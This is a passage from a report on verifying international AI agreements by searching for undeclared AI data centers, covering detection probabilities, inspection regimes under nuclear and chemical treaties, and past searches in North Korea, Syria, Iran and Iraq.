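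The rate also depends on the region. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets* reports that 20 metropolitan areas or US states have 60% of the capacity of these very large data centers, and that Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing together have 17%. A building with rows of chillers near Beijing is most likely an ordinary data center, but the same building would have fewer innocent explanations in a region with few data centers.

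### What finding nothing proves

If searchers think there is a 20% chance that a country has one hidden facility, then out of 1,000 such countries, 200 would have a facility and 800 would not. A search with an overall sensitivity of 81% finds 162 of the 200 facilities and misses 38. It finds nothing in 838 countries, of which 38, or about 4.5%, have a facility. A search with a sensitivity of 30% misses 140, so the chance of a hidden facility after an empty search is 140 in 940, or about 15%.

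In general, if p is the probability before the search and d is the search's overall sensitivity:

probability after an empty search = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

| Probability before | d = 30% | d = 60% | d = 81% | d = 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 16% | 4.8% |

The d in this formula covers the whole search, so it is lower than the sensitivity of the filters. Suppose clear images cover 90% of the country, the filters find 81% of the facilities there, inspectors visit 45% of the candidates, and they recognize 95% of the real facilities they visit:

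0.90 × 0.81 × 0.45 × 0.95 = 31%

A search with good filters can therefore fall in the weakest column of the table, mostly because inspectors did not check every candidate site.

Repeating the search every year helps if the misses are independent. With a d of 30%, the chance of missing a facility five years in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%, and five empty searches would reduce a 20% suspicion to 4%. But if the search missed the facility because its cooling equipment is indoors, it would miss it every year, and the suspicion would remain near 15% however many times the search was repeated.

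The same arithmetic applies to splitting a hidden project across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers may increasingly be able to train one model across many data centers, which would let them use smaller sites. If each of ten small sites had only a 15% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, close to the chance of finding a single site with a d of 81%. Splitting the project lowers the risk of discovery only if the smaller sites are much harder to find or share a hiding method that works.

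Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centers. Smuggling and false paperwork cause errors in chip records, but they have little to do with how a building looks from above, so the two methods could complement each other. If the search had a d of 30% and an independent audit of chip records had a 70% chance of revealing a diversion, the combined d would be 79%.

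### Where the starting probability comes from

Searchers can at least try to measure d, but nobody can calculate p in the same way. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be enough for 66 sites with 10,000 each. However, the smuggling broke US export rules, and the buyers may be running the chips in ordinary commercial data centers that China would be willing to declare. The estimate is better evidence that large numbers of chips can drop out of official records than that any government has hidden a facility.

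A high tracking rate for chips can be misleading too. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports the group's estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That figure is not a good value for d, because the chips in a secret facility are more likely than most to be among those the trackers miss. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten start from.

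Two governments could therefore agree on how good a search was and still disagree on whether an empty result was reassuring. With a d of 81%, a government that initially saw a 5% chance of a hidden facility would lower its estimate to 1% after an empty search, while one that started at 50% would still see a 16% chance. An agreement between rivals has to satisfy the more suspicious government, which needs a higher d to be reassured.

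### Testing the search on known sites

The most direct way to measure d is to have searchers look for data centers whose locations the testers know but the searchers don't. The testers would have to keep those sites out of the classifier's training data and put them through the whole search process, including cloud cover and the limit on visits. The share the searchers find is an estimate of d.

Enough sites are known for a first attempt. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 775 data centers outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026, and Epoch adds new ones as it verifies them. Someone could train a classifier on the August list, run it over whole regions and see how many of the later additions it finds.

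A small test leaves d uncertain. If searchers found 18 of 20 withheld sites, a 95% confidence interval for d would run from 68% to 99%. If the probability of a hidden facility was 20% before the search, an empty search would lower it to between about 0.3% and 7%, depending on where d fell in that interval.

The average can also hide a complete failure on one kind of site. Epoch AI estimated that, as of early 2025, an earlier list of computing clusters covered 43% of Meta's computing power, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon Web Services' and none of Apple's. The average for eight companies was 15%. A treaty search would need separate figures for large and small sites, indoor and outdoor cooling, and grid and private power.

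Tests on openly operated sites cannot measure the effect of concealment. A government could run a more realistic test by having one team hide a few test clusters on its own territory and another team search for them. This would be expensive, and the hiding team might not think of the methods a foreign government would use.

### Comparing two search teams

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many in a second catch already have marks. Two search teams that do not share their results can do something similar:

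estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose team A finds 60 data centers, team B finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. A found 40 of B's 50, so A's sensitivity is about 80%. Dividing A's 60 sites by 80% gives an estimated total of 75. The teams found 70 different sites between them, so both missed about five.

The method fails if both teams have the same blind spot. Suppose the country has another 25 data centers with indoor cooling that neither team could recognize. The teams' lists, and therefore the estimate, would not change, but the true total would be 100. A's sensitivity would be 60% instead of 80%, and 30 sites would be missing from both lists instead of five.

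Two teams searching for the same data centers should use different evidence. If both read the same news and permits, they would probably find many of the same sites and overestimate the share they can detect, because some sites appear in neither. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI expects some data centers to be so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them. It would be better for one team to use satellite images and the other to use electricity records or chip sales.

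### Checking the rejected places

Searchers can also choose places at random from those that screening rejected and look at them more closely. Archaeologists rarely do this, and it is less useful for finding hidden data centers because there are so few of them. If 300 random checks find nothing, the share of hidden facilities among the rejected places is probably below 1%. (Dividing three by the number of checks gives an approximate 95% upper limit.) But 1% of 198,000 rejected buildings is 1,980, so the result barely helps distinguish five hidden facilities from none.

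Ordinary data centers are common enough for such a test to work. ABI Research's *Top 25 Largest Data Center Companies* counts 2,396 operating in the United States in 2025. Suppose they were all among the 200,000 buildings and a classifier built to find any data center missed 20% of them, or 479. Analysts who closely examined 3,000 rejected buildings would expect to find about seven of the missed data centers. They could then estimate the classifier's sensitivity at roughly 67% to 91%, and the seven examples of what it misses could be more useful than that percentage. Most of these checks would need only sharper images, so they wouldn't use up treaty inspections.

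Random inspections make sense only for a short list. Twenty random visits a year among 198,000 rejected buildings would have a 0.01% chance of reaching a single hidden facility. Among the 400 rejected buildings with a steady load above 10 megawatts, the chance would be 5% if the facility was one of them. That is low, but changing the building's appearance would not reduce it, because inspectors would choose at random.

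## Confirming a suspected site on the ground

A site that is still a candidate after remote screening could be a Bitcoin mine or a paper mill. To confirm it, investigators have to find out whether it is a data center, whether it is running, whether it holds AI chips and, under some agreements, what the chips are doing. A thermal-imaging flight can detect the building's heat, and a meter on the power supply can measure its electricity use, without anyone entering the building. Both usually need the consent of the government under suspicion.

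### From a closer look to a chip count

The table lists the checks from least to most intrusive. The "host" is the government of the country where the site is. The entries are rough judgments that assume nobody at the site is trying to deceive the investigators.

| Check | Is it a data center? | Is it running? | Does it hold AI chips? | What are they doing? | Who must agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
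| New satellite images | often clear | sometimes clear | no | no | nobody |
| Drone or aircraft photographs | usually clear | often clear | no | no | host |
| Thermal flight | some evidence | yes | no | no | host |
| Meter on the power feed | some evidence | yes | no | weak evidence | host, utility |
| Visit to the perimeter | usually clear | yes | no | no | host |
| Entry | yes | yes | usually clear | no | host, often the owner |
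| Chip count and identification | yes | yes | yes, and how many | no | host, owner, operator |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that a country can use alone from those that need access from the country it suspects. It puts aerial observation in the first group. That is right for satellites, but flying a drone low over a rival country's data center without permission would violate that country's airspace.

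Searchers with a short list of candidates can afford to photograph each site many times. At $300 per square kilometer, imaging one square kilometer around each of the 44 candidates in the earlier example would cost about $13,000 per pass, or $690,000 for weekly images over a year, though suppliers may require larger orders. Repeated images could show steam from cooling towers on cold mornings or trucks delivering equipment, but they could not show what is in the racks.

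### Heat and electricity

SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a thermal drone flight over the cloud company Nebius's data center in Vineland, New Jersey, which is planned as six 50-megawatt units. Industry records listed the first two units as operational, with startup dates of October 2025 and February 2026. On March 9, 2026, the first building looked finished in images from the drone's ordinary camera, with cooling equipment across the roof. The thermal camera showed that this equipment was uniformly cold, and SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. The second building was still a steel frame with some wall panels.

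This account comes from SynMax, which sells such flights and published no temperatures or power records that would let outsiders check its conclusion. But the result is plausible, since a 50-megawatt building running anywhere near full load would have to release its heat somewhere. The flight also corrected a record that satellite photographs alone might not have corrected.

A treaty inspector could not rely on a cold roof as much as SynMax did, because a host that knows when a flight is coming can shut the chips down beforehand. A cold roof would show only that the site was idle that day, though a warm roof would be good evidence that something inside is using power. Frequent flights at short notice would discourage such shutdowns, because the host would lose computing time with each one.

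Electricity use is harder to disguise for long. A technician can clamp a sensor around each cable entering the site and work out the power from the current and the voltage. A 10-megawatt site on a 34.5-kilovolt line draws about 170 amps through each of three cables. A week of readings would show whether the load stays flat overnight. The utility or the host has to cooperate, because the sensor must be installed at a substation or inside the fence. The sensor also doesn't measure any power the site generates itself. Wasil and colleagues note that a government could also obtain grid data by espionage, but they expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations.

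A power meter cannot identify the machines at a site, because a Bitcoin mine could draw the same constant power. It can also give only a rough idea of computing capacity, as at Google's Omaha site.

Power readings may also give some indication of what a site is computing. During training, thousands of chips compute and pause together, which can make the load swing from second to second. But an operator could smooth out the swings with batteries or pointless calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this kind of workload classification as probably difficult against a determined state, though more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code.

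### Inside the building

Scher and colleagues expect anyone who walks into a large data center to recognize it immediately from the server racks and cooling equipment. They suggest, for example, that inspectors visit aluminum smelters to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data center. Inspectors who go inside should also be able to tell a Bitcoin mine from an AI data center. Mining machines contain specialized chips that are useless for AI and need only a slow network connection, whereas an AI cluster has thick bundles of fast cable between its servers.

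Ordinary servers and AI servers can look similar from the front, so inspectors would want to open some. They would not need to open all of them. Suppose an operator says that 1,250 servers hold ordinary processors, but one in ten actually holds eight AI chips, for a total of 1,000. If inspectors choose 30 servers at random, the chance that they see no AI chips is:

0.9³⁰ = 4%

Inspectors could then read the chips' model names and serial numbers and compare them with the chip register that an agreement would require each country to keep. If a serial number was missing from the register or registered to another site, inspectors could use it to start tracing how the chip got there.

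None of this shows what the chips are doing, but for an undeclared facility that often doesn't matter. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the undeclared cluster is itself a violation, even if it is only used to answer customers' questions. If an agreement covered only large training runs, inspectors would also have to see logs, code or network traffic.

### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest legal match to archaeological fieldwork, because its inspectors would start from a remote signal and then search an area on foot. According to the treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), the organization set up to run the treaty, any member country can request an inspection. The evidence must come from the treaty's network of monitoring stations, a country's own technical means such as satellites, or both. The request must give the estimated position and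 time of the suspected explosion, with margins of error, and a map showing the boundaries of the proposed search area, which can't exceed 1,000 square kilometers.

The treaty's Executive Council, a committee of member countries, has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favor. Inspectors must arrive in the country within six days of the request and start work within another 72 hours. They begin with photographs, radiation measurements, samples, and instruments that detect aftershocks. They send in a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and unless a majority of the council then votes to stop, they may add magnetic mapping, ground-penetrating radar and electrical measurements. Drilling comes last and needs a separate vote. The inspection can last 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more.

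The rules would work badly for a data center because they limit access to buildings. Inspectors may not enter most buildings until the council has let the inspection continue, which could be a month after the request. Even then they must show that they cannot do the job from outside, and in exceptional cases the host may still refuse. The host can also declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total. A single site of the maximum size would have room for 2,000 data centers of 10 megawatts each. Inspectors may watch such a site from its boundary, and a few of them may enter for specific tasks if they show that they need to.

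The treaty also allows less thermal imaging than the archaeological comparison might suggest. It guarantees one overflight of at most 12 hours, with binoculars and ordinary cameras. Inspectors may use infrared cameras only on additional flights, which need the host's consent.

The treaty is not in force, so nobody has ever carried out an inspection under it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the treaty as not on track to enter into force.

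### The nuclear Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an add-on to countries' inspection agreements. According to the IAEA, the main aim was to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. Visits under the protocol are called "complementary access".

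Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA decides when to request access, either to check that a place has no undeclared nuclear material or to resolve a question about a country's declaration. No country has to make an accusation, and no council has to vote. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the notice period as at least 24 hours for any location the agency specifies, and as little as two hours for certain visits to declared facilities. Each request names a location, so the protocol sets no limit in square kilometers.

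Although the right covers "any location", at a place the country has not declared the protocol allows inspectors to take environmental samples, such as surface wipes, but not to search freely. If the country cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy the agency at a neighboring place or by other means. Sampling works well for uranium, which leaves traces that a laboratory can identify years later. AI chips leave no comparable traces, so the same clause in an AI agreement would help inspectors very little.

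Complementary access is nonetheless the only one of the three treaty procedures that has been used regularly. Baker writes that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often in countries with an Additional Protocol, because doing so is much easier politically. The agency also accepts tips from national intelligence services, which would be a natural way to pass on the results of a satellite search.

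### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection powers on paper. Under Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory. The member demanding the inspection must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, a looser standard than the test-ban treaty's. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A country that abuses the procedure may have to pay for the inspection.

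*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable for a challenge inspection. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before inspectors land. It must bring them to the site within 36 hours of landing, but the two sides can spend another 72 hours arguing over the boundary. Inspectors may therefore wait up to 108 hours after landing to get inside, and then have 84 hours to finish.

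While they wait, inspectors may point monitoring instruments at the site and take samples of air, soil and waste water from a 50-meter-wide strip around it. At a data center, they could probably tell from this strip whether the site was active by using a handheld thermal camera and counting the running fans. Inspectors may also check trucks leaving the site, but they are not allowed to search people or personal cars. That limit is reasonable for chemical production equipment but not for AI chips, because a car could carry dozens of them.

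Once inspectors are inside, the rules of "managed access" let the host protect secrets while it tries to show that it is complying. It can remove papers, log off computers, cover equipment, including computer systems, or have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. Covering computers makes sense when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but in a data center the same rule could let the host cover the racks they came to inspect. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means, such as lifting part of the cover, that anything it covers is innocent.

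No country appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Some officials and analysts have worried that the right to request one will stop deterring violations if nobody uses it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. One likely reason for the reluctance is that an accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence and may get an inconclusive report, which the accused would present as an acquittal.

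### Inspection clauses in AI proposals

Most proposals for AI agreements treat inspections mainly as a way to check declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips in data centers and install cameras, chiefly to ensure that declared chips stay where they are. These measures need no new technology and could start immediately. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors assess a data center's size and its compliance with hardware rules, and they recognize that governments may find such visits intrusive.

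The draft by Scher and colleagues has a detailed procedure for undeclared sites, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party may request a challenge inspection on credible information. Once the agreement's Executive Council calls for one, the host has 24 hours to provide access. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles that leave, including personal cars, which the convention exempts. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. A country has to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

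| | Test-ban treaty | Additional Protocol | Chemical convention | Scher and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may ask | any party | the IAEA | any party | any party |
| Who decides | 30 council votes needed | the IAEA | three-quarters of council can block | council consensus needed |
| Evidence | monitoring data or national technical means | a question, or need for assurance | "all appropriate information" | credible information |
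| Area | up to 1,000 km² | a named location | a perimeter around a site | a suspected site |
| Longest wait for access | 9 days from request, longer for buildings | 24 hours' notice is the minimum | 108 hours after landing | 24 hours after council decision |
| Use so far | none | regular | apparently none | proposal only |

The draft differs from its chemical model in who approves inspections. Its council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must approve any inspection, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The draft also sets no deadline for the council's decision, so the 24 hours may start long after the host first hears of the accusation.

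Both governments may refuse to sign without a veto. The draft also has the two countries run independent verification efforts with their own intelligence services, so they could keep investigating a site after a veto. But the chemical convention's rule is much better for getting inspectors into a hidden site in China or the United States, because the accused country has no vote and the inspection proceeds by default.

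### The time between the flag and the visit

The operator of a hidden data center can use any delay to load the evidence onto trucks, which nobody can do with a burial mound. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips weigh about 160 tonnes, or eight truckloads. Suppose a crew of two needs half an hour to unplug a server and load it. The 1,250 servers would then take:

1,250 × 0.5 = 625 crew-hours

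Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, inspectors may not reach the site until two days after the host learns where it is. Thirteen crews working around the clock could empty the building in that time. Twelve hours after the inspectors land, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, but it may keep those records itself.

With 24 hours' notice, the host would need 26 crews and would have to get eight heavy trucks past anyone watching the gate, which is much riskier. But at a site with 100 chips, two crews could finish in just over three hours and use one van. Short notice therefore protects an agreement with a high threshold fairly well, while an agreement with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would need inspectors who could arrive within an hour or two. The IAEA can visit declared facilities at two hours' notice partly because its inspectors are often already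 there. Inspectors posted at declared data centers could likewise visit suspected sites nearby at short notice.

An emptied building would still have its transformers, cooling and cable trays. Inspectors could conclude that it had been a data center and ask where the servers went, but they could not count the chips.

Domestic law can give a site additional warning. A US statute reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the government to notify a site's owner or operator in writing as soon as possible after the IAEA requests complementary access, and before that access takes place. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a host government take account of constitutional limits on searches. A government that wanted to stall could use such rules, and so could a company with a legitimate secret.

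### What a refusal reveals

Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation, or defining it as a violation in its own right. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent hosts refuse. Take a candidate from the earlier search, where the odds that a flagged building was a hidden facility were about 1 to 10. Suppose a guilty host refuses 80% of the time:

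| Share of innocent hosts that refuse | Odds after a refusal | Probability of a hidden facility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8 to 10 | 44% |
| 40% | 2 to 10 | 17% |
| 80% | 1 to 10 | 9% |

If innocent hosts refuse inspections as often as guilty ones, a refusal is not evidence of guilt. Good protection for secrets therefore helps the accuser as well as the host, because it removes innocent hosts' reasons to refuse. Defining refusal as a violation would also discourage innocent hosts from refusing, but a government with an important military secret might refuse anyway and accept the consequences.

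### Military and commercial secrets

The main objection to inspections is that they would help spies. An AI company's most valuable asset may be a file of model weights, the numbers that a training run produces, and a thief who copies it gets the model without paying for the training. A military site may hold secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Baker adds that operators may fear sabotage as well as theft. A government could also request an inspection just to spy on a rival's base.

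Baker replies that governments have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments also let inspectors get close to sensitive equipment at both kinds of site. These precedents are more encouraging for declared data centers than for challenge inspections, because a host can prepare a declared site for visitors, while the accuser chooses where a challenge inspection takes place.

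The Additional Protocol is an even weaker precedent for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. NTI (2021), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear security, points out that the US version covers only civilian facilities and excludes activities with direct national security significance. The United States also decides for itself when managed access applies. Its protocol is meant to help the IAEA develop better tools for use in countries without nuclear weapons, not to uncover hidden activity in the United States. If the United States and China insisted on the same exemption for AI, either government could hide chips on a military base that inspectors would have no right to enter.

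An inspector looking for an undeclared facility needs to learn very little, so the host could limit what the inspection reveals. It could switch off the servers, cover the screens and let inspectors open a random sample of machines. They would see the type and number of chips and perhaps the layout of the cooling, but no model weights or code. Other safeguards in existing treaties would carry over. The test-ban treaty lets the host check the inspectors' equipment, supply its own camera operator and keep photographs of unrelated sensitive sites. The chemical convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused country from the team.

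Checking what the chips are doing would expose much more than counting them. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record the traffic between chips or their power use and analyze it without revealing the underlying data, but many of these devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to fool them. An agreement that treats any large undeclared cluster as a violation does not need them at suspected sites. A military would still have to agree to let foreigners count its chips, and some governments consider that number secret.

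## What past searches for hidden facilities found

Governments have sometimes let foreigners into places they wanted to keep secret, and the records of those visits are the closest thing to field results for a treaty search. Most concern nuclear weapons. A few recent cases involve computers, which police in one case found while looking for cannabis.

### Empty tunnels in North Korea

In the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea agreed not to build new plutonium reactors. The United States came to suspect that it was building one inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri, in the country's northwest. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the suspicion began with 1989 satellite photographs of tunnels and pipelines under construction. It grew when analysts learned that the military crew that had built Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center, was also working there.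 The amount of excavated soil suggested room for a reactor, and the site's dams and pipelines could have been its cooling system. FAS's *Kumchangni* gives the volume as 400,000 cubic meters, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor.

The story reached the press in August 1998. Quinones (1998) replied in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that a photograph of a large construction site did not show what the site was for. C. Kenneth Quinones had been the US State Department's North Korea desk officer and had made 13 trips to the country. He wrote that North Korea put many factories and most military installations underground because of its experience of American bombing in the Korean War. He had also watched workers dig an enormous hall into a mountain to display gifts to the country's leader. Because tunnels were so common in North Korea, finding another one was weak evidence of a reactor.

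Quinones added that he had flown close to the reported location and seen nothing unusual, but he had probably looked at the wrong area. The press had placed the site northeast of Yongbyon, and it is to the northwest. His general point about tunnels still holds.

The Acronym Institute's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999) reports that talks about a visit began in November 1998 and ended in an agreement the following March. North Korea first demanded $300 million for access. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that North Korea accepted help growing potatoes instead, while the United States continued to send large amounts of food aid that it described as purely humanitarian. NTI treats the food, about 600,000 tons, as given in exchange for the visit.

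A US team of 14 arrived at the site on May 20, 1999, nine months after the leak and ten years after the first photographs. According to the State Department's account, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the team spent two days measuring and filming the tunnels, following a route it chose. Almost all were bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The US government concluded that the space was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a plant to extract plutonium, though substantial changes could make it usable. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found it unchanged a year later.

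The screening had therefore produced a false alarm, which the ground check corrected. Skeptics objected that North Korea might have removed something, since satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site shortly before the first visit. The State Department answered that construction had not reached the stage when nuclear equipment would arrive. That answer seems fairly strong, because a crew can remove machinery in a few weeks but would have trouble making a finished hall look like newly cut rock.

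The visit settled the question only for the tunnels. Albright and Faragasso (2026), in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, describe a suspected test site for nuclear weapon components about one kilometer away. Officials from several Asian governments had told their research institute that such a site existed near Kumchang-ri, but had not said exactly where. The analysts searched the area in Google Earth and found a bunker, a cleared pad and what look like blast craters. The bunker already appears in an image from 2010. Another group had labelled the same place a missile launch site, and no inspector has visited to check which interpretation is right.

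An earlier visit in North Korea was even less conclusive. According to Albright and Faragasso, North Korea let the IAEA visit an explosives test site beside Yongbyon in September 1992 but did not let it take environmental samples. North Korea claimed that the site was used to shape metal with explosives, and the inspectors could not disprove this.

### The reactor at Dair Alzour

The suspicion about Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, was correct, but official confirmation took far longer. Israel bombed a large box-shaped building there in September 2007, and the IAEA did not hear until April 2008 that it had been a nuclear reactor.

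| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Between April and August 2001 | construction starts |
| September 6, 2007 | Israel destroys the building |
| October 24, 2007 | a commercial image shows large-scale clearing and leveling |
| April 2008 | the IAEA receives the allegation |
| June 23, 2008 | IAEA inspectors visit |
| May 2011 | the IAEA calls the building "very likely" a reactor |
| August 2026 | inspectors return under a new Syrian government |
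| September 2026 | the IAEA reports that Syria had been building a reactor |

In a background briefing in April 2008, senior US officials said they had received indications by 2005 that North Korea was helping with a project somewhere in the region. They searched satellite images and found a large building they could not explain. In 2007 they identified it as a reactor, with the help of photographs that someone had taken on the ground and inside. A tip had narrowed the search to one region, satellite images had produced a candidate, and close-range evidence had confirmed it. This sequence is very close to the archaeological one, although here spies collected the close-range evidence.

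The IAEA's analysis of a photograph supported the allegation that Syria had also added walls and roof sections to the building to hide the shape underneath.

Much of the evidence was gone by the time inspectors arrived. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) says that Syria opened every remaining building on the site but supplied no documents. Laboratories found particles of processed uranium in the soil. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles and pointed out that one sample contained three particles while four others from within 30 meters contained none. In November 2008 the IAEA still could not rule out a non-nuclear use.

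The cooling system became some of the best remaining evidence. Inspectors found that pumps at the river could supply enough water for a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat, about what a data center with 25,000 H100-equivalents gives off. Syria said the destroyed building was for missiles and that the pumps served a water treatment plant five kilometers away. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), a later report with the same title, found that before the bombing the pumps were connected to the destroyed building, not the treatment plant. Syria laid the pipe to the plant afterward, and a missile building would not have needed that much water.

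On May 2, 2008, the IAEA asked to visit three other sites that member countries had linked to the reactor. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers shortly after the request, and Syria did not let the inspectors in. Three years later, the IAEA still could not assess what any of the three sites was for.

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, inspectors visited several sites in August 2026, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, then said that the reactor had been almost complete and lacked only its fuel, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026). ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that the reactor's configuration suited producing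 material for weapons.

Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) adds that the new Syrian authorities had pointed out one of the sites the inspectors visited. The inspectors also found 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal at a newly declared site, according to Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026). By the IAEA's rule of thumb, 10 tonnes of natural uranium is enough for one weapon. Uranium is so dense that a solid block of 73 tonnes would take up less than four cubic meters. Like unplugged chips in a warehouse, the metal needed no cooling and produced almost no signs that a satellite could detect.

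### Natanz and Fordow

Iran built its uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow partly or wholly underground. In both cases, other intelligence seems to have come before public satellite images.

An exiled Iranian opposition group announced in August 2002 that Iran had a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Baker thinks US intelligence had probably already told the IAEA about it. In December, analysts in Washington published commercial satellite images and argued that the site was for enrichment. IAEA inspectors got there in February 2003, six months after the announcement. They found more than 100 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in a pilot plant designed for about 1,000. They also found underground halls meant for some 50,000 more.

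In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, Fordow, and four days later the United States, Britain and France announced its discovery. Baker cites a report that Iran disclosed the plant only after learning that Western intelligence had found it. Inspectors visited a month later, before Iran had installed any centrifuges. The IAEA then bought old satellite images of the site, which showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Apparently nobody outside the intelligence services had known to look at these images earlier.

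The intelligence agencies have published little about how they found either plant. Satellites may well have contributed, so the public record does not establish that a human source came first. It shows only that the IAEA and the public did not find the plants by searching images.

In *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) explain that a centrifuge plant is hard to find from above because it is small, looks like other industry, uses little electricity and needs no cooling infrastructure. They consider a reactor of about 30 megawatts much easier to find, because it is large and looks fairly unusual. A data center of the same power gives off similar heat to the reactor but may look as ordinary as the centrifuge plant. Glaser and Niemeyer expect stores of nuclear warheads to be among the hardest sites to find, because few exist and they have no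 obvious common appearance that software could learn to recognize.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA missed a secret nuclear program in Iraq. Baker writes that Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon using buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The outside world learned of this only after Iraq lost the war. So when US and British intelligence reported in 2002 that Iraq again had banned weapons, an inspection that found nothing was unlikely to reassure anyone who remembered the earlier failure.

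UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with unusually strong powers. They needed no invitation to a site, gave no notice, and almost always got in promptly. By the time they left in March 2003, the team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. The IAEA had visited 141 sites by early March and found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program.

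Many of these were routine visits to places the UN already knew about, so the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested are a better test. Hans Blix, who led the larger team, later recalled about 30 visits to such sites. Inspectors found something at three of them, but they found no weapons of mass destruction at any. The United States invaded anyway, then searched for more than a year with its own large team and also found no stockpiles.

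Satellite images were part of the original case. US analysts believed that tanker trucks parked at Iraqi depots were decontamination vehicles for chemical weapons, although the same kind of truck could carry water or fight fires. A US commission that reviewed the intelligence in 2005 also found that the United States had begun to photograph suspected sites more often, and that analysts had partly mistaken the increase in pictures for an increase in activity. Anyone monitoring possible data centers could make the same error, since a site photographed every week will appear to receive more trucks than an equally busy one photographed twice a year. Comparing the number of trucks per image, rather than the total, would help avoid this.

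The ground checks in Iraq seem to have worked, because the later, much more intrusive search produced the same result. But they did not change the decision to invade. Inspectors had visited only some of the suspected places, and governments that were already convinced could attribute each empty building to good hiding. Iraq is also a poor guide to how much access a treaty would provide, because it had lost a war and faced the threat of another, a position the United States and China are unlikely to accept.

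### Bitcoin mines found by heat and stolen power

Police and electricity companies have searched for hidden computers more often than arms inspectors have. They usually want Bitcoin mines that steal electricity.

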